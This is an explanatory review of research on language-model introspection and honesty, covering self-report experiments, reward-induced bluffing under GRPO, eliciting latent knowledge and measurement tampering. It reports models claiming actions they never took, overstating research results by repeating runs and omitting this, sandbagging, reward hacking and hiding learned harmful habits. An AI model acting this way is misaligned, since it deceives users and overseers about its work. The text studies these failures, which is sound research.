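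Similar mismatches occur when a model writes out its reasoning before the answer. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the tracing found the intermediate step that the text described. But when the model had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted answer. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, so the missing calculation is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the backwards reasoning, which the researchers could trace.

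### Correct reports of learned preferences

Other experiments show that models can sometimes report what they have learned without any examples of such reports. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. Each character had five randomly chosen weights, between −100 and 100, for features such as ceiling height. The character preferred the option with the higher total

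$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value for feature $i$, rescaled so that different features are comparable, and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and closeness to shops a weight of −50. A flat that scores 0.9 on ceilings and 0.8 on shops gets 72 − 40 = 32. One that scores 0.5 and 0.1 gets 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth chooses it if the flats are otherwise the same.

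The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights that each model actually used from its later choices, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighted each feature. The model could not guess the weights from common sense, because they were random, and it could not look back at its choices, because they were in other conversations. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

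Training improved the reports. The researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested preferences that the models already had, for characters who had never appeared in the training data:

| Model | Preferences tested | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Learned in the experiment | 0.54 | 0.74 |
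| GPT-4o-mini | Learned in the experiment | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Already present | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Already present | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The improvement on existing preferences matters more because the training had not supplied any of those weights. But the improvement was on the same kind of question, so it doesn't show that a model could learn to describe how it adds or plays chess.

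### Why the report can lag behind the skill

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models so they could look inside the networks and follow the reports during training. They trained the models only to make choices. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) learned to choose well long before its reports became accurate. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the target preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became as accurate.

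The difference may depend on where the network stores what it learns. In models with inaccurate reports, the added weights that mattered most for choices were around layer 49, while those that mattered most for reports were around layer 38. In models with accurate reports, both peaked at layer 38. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the mechanism that puts information into words can use only what is available early enough. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported inaccurately became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

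A good self-report must be both accurate and grounded, which Atkinson and colleagues define as being caused by the process it describes. A model could learn to describe its habits correctly without using the process that produces them. To look for grounding, the team measured how far a model's choices and reports depended on the same parts of its network. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't yet establish that an individual model's reports are grounded.

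### Training models to describe themselves

Developers want models to report habits that nobody thought to ask about. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model different known habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single add-on, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own habit. When tested on habits the adapter had not been trained on, models using it described them in 37.7 percent of cases at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3 percent at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10 percent at every size, so the larger models gained more from the training.

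The adapter also produces false alarms. For two models that deliberately underperformed in tests, 33 percent of its reports mentioned such behaviour, but so did about 16 percent of its reports on models that did not. Another model had learned 52 habits that all served to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of them, but never their purpose.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a similar difference between narrow and open questions. Their program looks for odd behaviour, changes the prompt and checks whether the behaviour changes. The model Gemma 3 misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Training models to predict whether a given change would alter their answers improved their predictions on new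 kinds of prompts, including a type of test left out of the training. Training them to explain their behaviour in free text gave weaker and mixed results.

This makes sense given what can be graded in training. Anyone can check whether renaming a parameter would change the model's answer by renaming it and running the model again. There is no such test for a free-form explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues regard many of the explanations in their training data as partly wrong.

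*Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides some evidence that self-description training does more than teach a model a fixed description, which would go out of date as the model changes. In its experiments, the models' behaviour drifted during training while the descriptions they were learning from stayed the same. The models' self-descriptions matched their new behaviour better than they matched the training descriptions.

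### Tests on larger models

The experiments with hidden rules used small models, so it would be useful to know whether the largest ones explain themselves better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made decisions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Other language models then predicted what it would decide in a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

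$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, for a score of 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some information about its decisions that an outsider lacks.

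Scores rose steadily with model size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong, and the rate was still 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

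*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5. It compared models' descriptions of their own tendencies with their behaviour and found that three frontier models were not detectably more accurate than six smaller ones. The frontier models' predictions about themselves matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. They had become better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not how they themselves differ from other assistants.

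The two results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues asked about a decision that the model had just made or was about to make, so the explanation could draw on some of the same computation. A question about general tendencies involves no particular decision, and a model can answer it fairly well by describing a typical assistant.

Even apparent successes can have simpler causes. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input did as well, so the models may not have used any inside information. In the best-known test of another kind, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices. Singh and colleagues found that four models often reported an insertion when only the prompt's wording had pushed them towards the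 concept. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against such mistakes, but note that the reports could come from stored knowledge about the models' preferences rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### People also give reasons they did not use

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't report what influenced their decisions and give a plausible account instead. A doctor who recognises an illness at a glance may justify the diagnosis by listing symptoms from a textbook, much as Claude described carrying the 1. It might therefore seem unfair to ask more of a language model than of a human expert.

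Trained models are roughly as good as people at their best on the narrow task of reporting the weights they use. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found between the weights people report and those they use is about 0.80, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for the trained models. Other studies have found people to be much less accurate.

The comparison with human explanations offers limited reassurance. We trust a doctor mainly because of a record of correct diagnoses, and other doctors can check the stated reasons against the patient's condition, whether or not those reasons led to the diagnosis. A system more competent than any person would still have a track record, but fewer people could check its reasons. Language models also learn from human explanations. If people often describe a tidy method that they did not use, a model that imitates them will learn to do the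 same, even when describing a computation that no person has ever carried out.

### Inability and dishonesty

A model can give a false explanation honestly. If the part of Claude that writes explanations has no information about the parallel paths, "I carried the 1" may well be its best guess about how Claude did the sum, which would make it an honest mistake in Friedl and colleagues' sense. Atkinson and colleagues' results also fit this description if the learned preferences appear too late in the network for the report to use them. Rewarding such a model for sincerity would achieve little until information about its own processing could reach its reports.

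A system is dishonest only if it represents the true account and outputs another, which is hard to establish from a false explanation alone. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on 56 models that other researchers had given harmful habits and then trained not to admit them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described the habit at least some of the time. The information must have been somewhere in the network, but the adapter changes how the network works, so it might have created a route from the habit to the report that didn't exist before.

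Better evidence would come from an unmodified model that gives a true account when nothing depends on it and a false one when the false one is rewarded more. An inability to report the truth can't explain that pattern. Some kinds of outcome training produce models that could report the truth but are rewarded for not doing so.

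## When does rewarding correct outcomes teach a model to bluff?

An automatic checker can often confirm one answer to a question but not the opposite one. Training with such a checker may reward a model more for a claim the checker can't test than for a true claim the model might fail to prove. Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when this happens and tested the prediction on small language models in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026).

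One task in the experiment is to say whether a computer program is correct. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, because it may still fail on an input that nobody tried. The verdict "buggy" can therefore come with a certificate, evidence that a checker can test, which here is a counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong result. One program should find a given term of an arithmetic progression but counts one step too few. If the progression starts at 1 and rises by 2, the fifth term is 9, but the program returns 7. A model that answers "buggy" and names this input has proved its verdict.

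The verdict "correct" has no certificate, so the reward either pays for it on trust or doesn't pay for it at all. Bottman and Oblomkov's reward pays on trust:

| Program | Pay for "correct" | Pay for "buggy" with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | $b$ | $r$ if the checker accepts the counterexample, otherwise 0 |
| Correct | $b$ | 0 |

Calling a buggy program "correct" is a bluff that gets rewarded because the checker cannot test the verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov had tests that would have exposed every buggy program, but they deliberately didn't run them, so that each buggy program would represent one whose bug ordinary tests would miss.

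### A sure payment against a gamble

They trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model answers each question several times (eight in these experiments). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the group. GRPO then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

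Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ answers about a buggy program are bluffs and the rest offer a counterexample, which the checker accepts with probability $p$. A bluff earns $b$ and an attempt earns $pr$ on average, so the expected group average is $\frac{1}{n}[kb + (n-k)pr]$. Subtracting it from the two rewards gives the expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

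In any group that contains both kinds of answer, training favours the attempts if $pr$ is greater than $b$, or

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

For example, let $p = 0.77$ and $b = 1$. If the reward for an accepted counterexample is 1.2, an attempt gets 0.77 × 1.2 = 0.92 on average, which is less than the bluff's reward of 1. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, the bluffs have an expected advantage of about +0.04 and the attempts about −0.04, so the model learns to bluff. If the reward for a counterexample is 1.4, an attempt gets 1.08 on average and the signs reverse. The average rewards are equal when a counterexample's reward is 1/0.77, or about 1.30.

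A model could recognise every buggy program and still earn less by saying so, because $p$ measures only how often it can produce evidence that the checker accepts. Greater competence therefore protects against bluffing only if it also makes the model better at producing such evidence. A superhuman system could have a low $p$ even when its evidence is sound, if the checker can't follow that evidence.

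### Seven tests of the threshold

Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language, instead of code. In each problem, the model gets facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. It can certify "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a complete list of what does follow. The problems come in pairs that differ by one term in one rule, so the model can't tell them apart by length. To imitate the code task, the model gets a reward of $b$ for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, so it can bluff by giving that answer when the goal is underivable.

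Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with 3 billion parameters on proofs two or three levels deep. For two further conditions, they first raised the model's success rate $p$ by rewarding only valid certificates, a step they call sharpening. The other three conditions used two code models and a model that could answer "I don't know" to school maths problems.

They define honesty as the share of the cases at stake, such as buggy programs, in which the model gives the verdict that carries a certificate. A run survives if this share is at least 60 percent at the end of training and collapses if it is at most 20 percent. This measures whether verdicts are truthful, not whether they are honest, since a model that called every program buggy would score 100 percent.

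The table gives the nearest tested values of $pr/b$ on either side of the change, with $p$ measured before reinforcement learning:

| Condition | $p$ | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
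| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. This is a good result for a formula with no adjustable constants, although some of the gaps are wide and many of the entries are each based on a single run.

In the maths condition, "I don't know" earns a guaranteed reward of 0, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to all three rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$, and the break-even penalty is $p/(1-p)$, or 2.34. With a penalty four times as large, both runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" on at least 99 percent of problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. The penalty was meant to discourage guessing, but it taught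 the model to deny knowing answers it could work out.

### Why some runs survived below the threshold

In two conditions, models survived at ratios slightly below 1. The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but a checker rewards only valid certificates, so training also makes the model better at producing them. In the example with $b = 1$ and $r = 1.2$, a counterexample becomes the better choice once $p$ rises from 0.77 to above 0.83.

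To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. When a model correctly answered "underivable", the lottery gave it a reward of $r$ with probability equal to the original $p$, regardless of the certificate. The checker and the lottery gave the same average reward at the start, but under the lottery a model could not increase its reward by producing better certificates.

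Four pairs of runs on two-level proofs started at a ratio of 0.95. In all four runs with the checker, honesty fell sharply at first, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. All four lottery runs collapsed. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. Across all nine pairs that started below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while every lottery run collapsed.

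The success rate could also have risen because the model stopped attempting the hard problems. Bottman and Oblomkov checked this by measuring how often the original model had succeeded on the same problems. In the four runs at 0.95, easier problems accounted for about one percentage point of a 12-point gap, and better certificates for the other 11.

They call the process a race. Below the threshold, each update makes attempts rarer, which gives the model fewer chances to improve. If the success rate rises far enough while attempts are still common, honesty recovers. Otherwise, the attempts die out, leaving the checker nothing to reward. The result can depend on chance. At a ratio of 0.93, two runs that differed only in the order of their training data ended at 76 and 35 percent.

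Bottman and Oblomkov built a mathematical model of the race and recorded its prediction for three runs on three-level proofs at a ratio of 0.92 before those runs had finished. The model gave each run a 4 to 13 percent chance of surviving, and none did. The three runs still ended between 20 and 47 percent honest, while the three matching lottery runs ended at almost zero, as predicted.

### The pull from programs that really are correct

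The simple formula also leaves out programs without bugs. Training on those programs rightly makes the verdict "correct" more likely, but it also makes that verdict more likely on buggy programs, because the network partly relies on the same weights for both.

To include this effect, let $h$ be the probability that the model calls a particular program buggy. A group of answers teaches the model which verdict pays better only if it contains both verdicts, so a program's influence is proportional to $h(1-h)$. This is largest when the two verdicts are equally likely and zero when the model always gives the same one. Let $W_t$ be the total influence of the buggy programs and $W_o$ that of the correct ones. The push towards "buggy" on a buggy program is then proportional to

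$$W_t(\tilde{p}r - b) - s\,W_o\,b.$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted by each program's influence, and $s$ measures how strongly an update on a correct program carries over to a buggy one. The last factor is $b$ because someone who calls a correct program buggy forgoes that payment. The push is positive when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}.$$

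(In Datalog, "derivable" with a valid proof earns a reward of 1, so the wrong verdict loses close to 1 rather than $b$, and $\kappa$ is proportionally larger.) For Qwen2.5-Coder, the two classes had almost equal influence before training, with $W_o/W_t = 1.04$. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated $s$ at 0.89 by comparing the directions in which the two kinds of program change the network, which makes $\kappa$ about 0.9. In terms of the ordinary success rate, $pr/b$ would have to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step.

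But $\kappa$ doesn't stay that large. The model soon learns to call nearly all the correct programs correct, and $W_o$ shrinks. A run that starts a little above a ratio of 1 should therefore become less honest at first and then recover. In Datalog with two-level proofs, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99 percent honest to between 84 and 94 percent, then climbed back to between 94 and 98 percent. The dip was much deeper on code, where someone who looked at the model after 30 steps would have concluded that the reward had failed. At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder called 66 percent of buggy programs buggy at the start, 0 percent within 30 steps, and only 39 percent after 100.

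Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the dip. In a single run on buggy programs alone, the same model called 92 percent of them buggy after ten steps, compared with 26 percent when it also trained on correct programs. This result supports the explanation, but training only on buggy programs isn't a practical remedy, because after 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy too.

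### Paying too much for the honest verdict

The carry-over also works in the other direction. If the reward for counterexamples is very large, training the model to answer "buggy" on buggy programs also pushes it towards that answer on correct ones. Answering "buggy" earns nothing on correct programs, but the carry-over can outweigh this direct discouragement. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would happen in both code models above a ratio of about 2.2.

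They trained each model once at a ratio of 2 and once at 3:

| Model | Ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5 | before training | 65% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5 | 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5 | 3 | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models caught far more bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy. On an equal mix of buggy and correct programs, Qwen2.5-Coder was right 73 percent of the time before training, about 77 percent after training at a ratio of 2, and 69 percent at a ratio of 3. At 3, its "honesty" score went up although it had become less reliable overall. The results are consistent with a limit near 2.2, but two ratios are too few to locate it precisely.

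On code, therefore, only a narrow range of ratios avoids both effects. Honesty falls at first unless the ratio is above about 2.1, and false accusations begin to spread above about 2.2.

### Starting generously and then cutting the reward

These results suggest training a model first at a high ratio with a real checker, which raises its success rate and lets $\kappa$ fall. Once the success rate is high enough, developers can reduce the reward for certificates to a level that would have led the original model to bluff. This should be safe if the new ratio, calculated with the model's current success rate, is above 1.

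Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on two-level proofs, training a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then for 100 steps with the lower rewards that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95. The model's success rate had by then risen to 0.87, so those rewards now gave it a ratio of 1.06. It stayed between 89 and 99 percent honest. Models trained with the lower rewards from the start fell to between 6 and 48 percent honest before they recovered.

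The difference was larger on three-level proofs, where the generous phase consisted of sharpening, which raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77. The three runs that began with this phase never fell below 67 percent after the rewards were cut, and ended at about 80 percent. Three other runs had the lower rewards from the start. They fell to between 4 and 15 percent, and none had recovered to 60 percent after 160 steps.

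The checker also seems to matter while the reward is high. When a lottery replaced it, the model stayed honest at the high rewards, but its success rate did not improve. After the reward cut, it dipped to 29 percent, though it still ended at 83 percent. A model can therefore look completely honest while the reward is high and still be likely to bluff when the reward changes.

Where both verdicts can have certificates, a simpler remedy is to reward the model only for certificates. The Datalog runs that used this reward stayed between 90 and 99.5 percent honest throughout. The schedule is useful where one verdict can't be certified, such as the verdict that a program is correct.

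### Do the bluffing models still represent the truth?

Bottman and Oblomkov argue that the models that call every goal derivable are bluffing, because their activations still distinguish derivable goals from underivable ones. If the models had lost the ability to recognise underivable goals, their false verdicts would be honest mistakes.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the activations of the model for two-level proofs. It classified 99 percent of new problems correctly. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of the model, where its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen derivable problem higher than a randomly chosen underivable one, and chance would give 0.5.

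But the probe also needs a cutoff. Originally, scores above zero meant "derivable" and scores below zero meant "underivable". In the collapsed models, the average score for underivable problems had risen from below zero to between +2 and +13, while derivable problems averaged between +22 and +27. With its original cutoff, the probe therefore misclassified 55 to 98 percent of the underivable problems as derivable. AUROC doesn't reflect this shift because it depends only on which problems score higher. Suppose underivable problems score around 8 and derivable ones around 25. With a cutoff of zero, almost everything would be classified as derivable, while a cutoff of 16 could separate the two groups well.

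This shows that training did not erase the information. New probes that Bottman and Oblomkov fitted to the collapsed models were right at least 97 percent of the time. Someone who knows the correct answers to a sample of problems could use them to find a new cutoff and recover the answers to the rest.

It doesn't show that the models know their verdicts are false. The original probe's outputs, read literally, match most of the false verdicts. The probe may also have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give. It read the activations at the end of the question, just before the verdict, and the original model's verdicts were almost always true, so a probe fitted to that model could hardly distinguish a derivable goal from a coming answer of "derivable". If so, the high AUROC could mean that a collapsed model leans towards "derivable" on every problem, but slightly less strongly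 on the underivable ones.

The recoveries give some further evidence that the model kept its ability to recognise underivable goals. One run at a ratio of 0.95 was 6 percent honest after 80 steps and 81 percent honest after 120. It seems unlikely that the model lost the ability and relearned it in 40 steps, but it is possible, because the checker was rewarding correct verdicts during those steps. The case for dishonesty would be much stronger if a collapsed model still used the right answer in another task where bluffing earned no reward.

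### How far the result extends

Bottman and Oblomkov's models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and trained for at most 200 steps per run. Nearly all the Datalog evidence comes from one model, and each code result comes from a single run. In the Datalog and code tasks, the models gave a verdict before they wrote the certificate. A larger model that reasons at length could look for a counterexample before choosing its verdict. It could then claim the larger reward whenever it found a counterexample and bluff only when it didn't, a strategy that the comparison between $pr$ and $b$ doesn't cover.

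The threshold also depends on details of the algorithm. The original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, but Bottman and Oblomkov left this step out. They calculate that including it would lower the threshold for two-level proofs from a ratio of about 1 to 0.77, but they didn't train any models with it.

Within these limits, the experiments show that the reward caused the large differences in the final verdicts. The matched runs started from the same model and differed only in how they rewarded certificates. Researchers can rarely make this kind of comparison for commercial systems, because developers don't publish the rewards they used or release versions trained with different ones.

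### Invented actions in o3

In 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken. It said it had run Python code when it had no tool for running code, and in one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop. When a user asked for a large prime number, it gave a number and claimed to have tested it. The number was not prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying error.

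These claims resemble bluffs, since a user who sees only the text can't check whether any code ran. The false statements are well documented, but their cause is uncertain. In the system card released with the model, OpenAI confirms that it trained the o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning on the models' written reasoning. This training plausibly rewarded correct final answers without penalising false accounts of how the model had reached them. Transluce suggested this as one explanation, and found the behaviour more often in OpenAI's o-series than in its GPT models. But the two families differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the reward caused the behaviour.

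Transluce also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on rewarding bluffing. The system discarded the model's reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had found an answer, the model had no record of what it had done. Without that record, it might have produced a plausible account instead, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. This could explain false answers to later questions, but not a false claim in the first reply. Researchers could test the explanation by keeping the reasoning in the conversation and measuring how many fewer actions the model invents.

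### Overstated research results

The research group Epoch AI found misleading reports by newer models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's improvement, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

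Both models reported better results than their work justified. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

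This case is more informative than o3's claims because it includes records of the models' reasoning. According to Owen and Bye, both models recognised that the repetitions would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repetitions as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. The models had put this into words while they worked, so a simple lack of information can't explain why the write-ups left it out.

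The records still don't show what caused the behaviour. Owen and Bye think it is probably reward hacking, where a system exploits how its work is scored instead of doing the task well. They also say it is unclear how much the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The models may have learned in earlier training that reports of success are rewarded more than reports of failure, but that is a conjecture. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a ratio like $pr/b$ for that training, or train a second copy with a different reward to see whether its reports improve.

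The write-ups also differ from the bluffs in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments because they misled mostly by omission. They described the new methods in detail but not how little those methods achieved, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work the methods were based on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a partial copy of the human researchers' method, which was probably in its training data, and did not mention the source. Owen and Bye say the write-ups by Sol and Fable 5 were not directly untrue, so a reward based on whether each sentence was true would have penalised little in them.

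## Does rewarding true answers produce an honest system?

The models that learned to call buggy programs correct did so because training rewarded verdicts that nobody had tested. Suppose instead that developers reward only answers they can check, and always check them correctly. Every reward then goes to a true answer, but a system can still earn all the rewards either by reporting what it has learned or by predicting what its graders will conclude. The difference matters for questions the graders can't answer, which are the ones people most need a superhuman system for.

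### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner can watch through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the vault's complicated machinery. The system contains a predictor, a network that uses the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

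Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might trap a robber, while another might let the robber take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos would show a diamond, so people would rate them equally. More cameras would make the trick harder, but the system would then search for actions that look good on all of them.

The predictor has to take the picture into account to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of information latent knowledge, because the predictor uses it without outputting it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the system to use that information when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room.

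### Two reporters with the same score

An obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions. Developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the situation into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while people would describe the diamond's location as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives the matching description. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

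In the training situations, people always reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Once the system finds a trick that people can't detect, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews contest proposals, considers two worlds with identical videos. In one, a diamond is safe in its vault, and in the other, someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A reporter that simulates what a human would conclude from the video gives the same answer in both, so one proposal was to reward reporters that respond to what is really happening. But a reporter could also vary its answers with something irrelevant, such as the temperature in the vault, and people who can't tell the two worlds apart would have trouble penalising that.

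Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, 2023) modelled the vault in short computer programs so that they could check where the diamond was. In each program, a protector and a robber change the vault's contents, and three measurements then look for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. In one case, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. Other code makes the vault report the right shine and name regardless of what it contains, so all three measurements wrongly indicate a diamond.

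The training data included simple programs without tampering, where the measurements were always right, and harder ones where they could be wrong. A model that received the correct labels for the hard programs easily learned to tell real diamonds from faked measurements. Without those labels, ordinary training may teach it only to predict the measurements. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of their four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

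### When truthful and honest answers coincide

Friedl and colleagues state ARC's problem mathematically and prove what correct grading can and can't guarantee. They use causal influence diagrams, which are cause-and-effect models with added nodes for a system's decision and its reward. In one example, a system reviews code. $Y$ is whether a program is correct, $D$ is the system's verdict and $E$ is the verdict of the engineer who grades the system. The system gets a reward of 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. Arrows into $D$ show what the system can observe.

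A diagram also shows how one change, such as harder programs, affects everything else. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under every such change.

Their first theorem, 4.1, concerns a system whose observations are enough to determine the true answer. Above some level of capability, the system's best guess is always right, so its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a system can do well under every change only if it has learned the causes at work. Let $\delta$ be the most expected reward that the system loses compared with the best policy. For the true answer $y^*$, the system's own probability then satisfies

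$$P_A(y^* \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \ge 1 - C\delta,$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the environment. If $C$ were 5, any $\delta$ below 0.1 would put the probability above one half and make the true answer the system's best guess.

Developers usually can't see a system's best guess, so they can't reward honesty directly. But they can reward true answers where they can check them, and this seems to solve the problem for a capable and well-informed system, whose honest answers are also true. However, the theorem doesn't show that training will produce a system that is either truthful or honest on new questions.

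### What a mistaken grader teaches

Theorem 5.1 covers graders who make learnable mistakes, so the system's best prediction of the grade sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Every robustly capable system is then an evaluation simulator. The reward goes to answers that match the grader's, so a system that always earns as much as possible has to repeat the grader's mistakes. Such a system also has an accurate model of the world, so its false answers are dishonest rather than mistaken.

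Random mistakes don't have this effect. If an engineer clicks the wrong button for 5 percent of programs, and nothing predicts which ones, the true verdict is still the best prediction of the grade. But suppose the engineer always approves a program whose comments say that someone has tested it. If this makes one grade in 100 wrong, an honest reviewer matches 99 percent of the grades and an evaluation simulator matches all of them.

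Real systems don't earn every possible reward, and sometimes this makes them more accurate than their graders. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation: a strong model, the student, learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and ends up with fewer errors than the supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse how this happens for simple, linear students. They split the supervisor's error into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it can't. The mean squared errors are

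$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } A + \|e_\parallel\|^2,$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student copies $e_\parallel$ and filters out $e_\perp$, so it beats its supervisor if $\|e_\perp\|^2$ is larger than $A$. In one example, the supervisors' average error is 5, and the student's error is either 3 or 6, depending on which part contains most of the supervisors' error.

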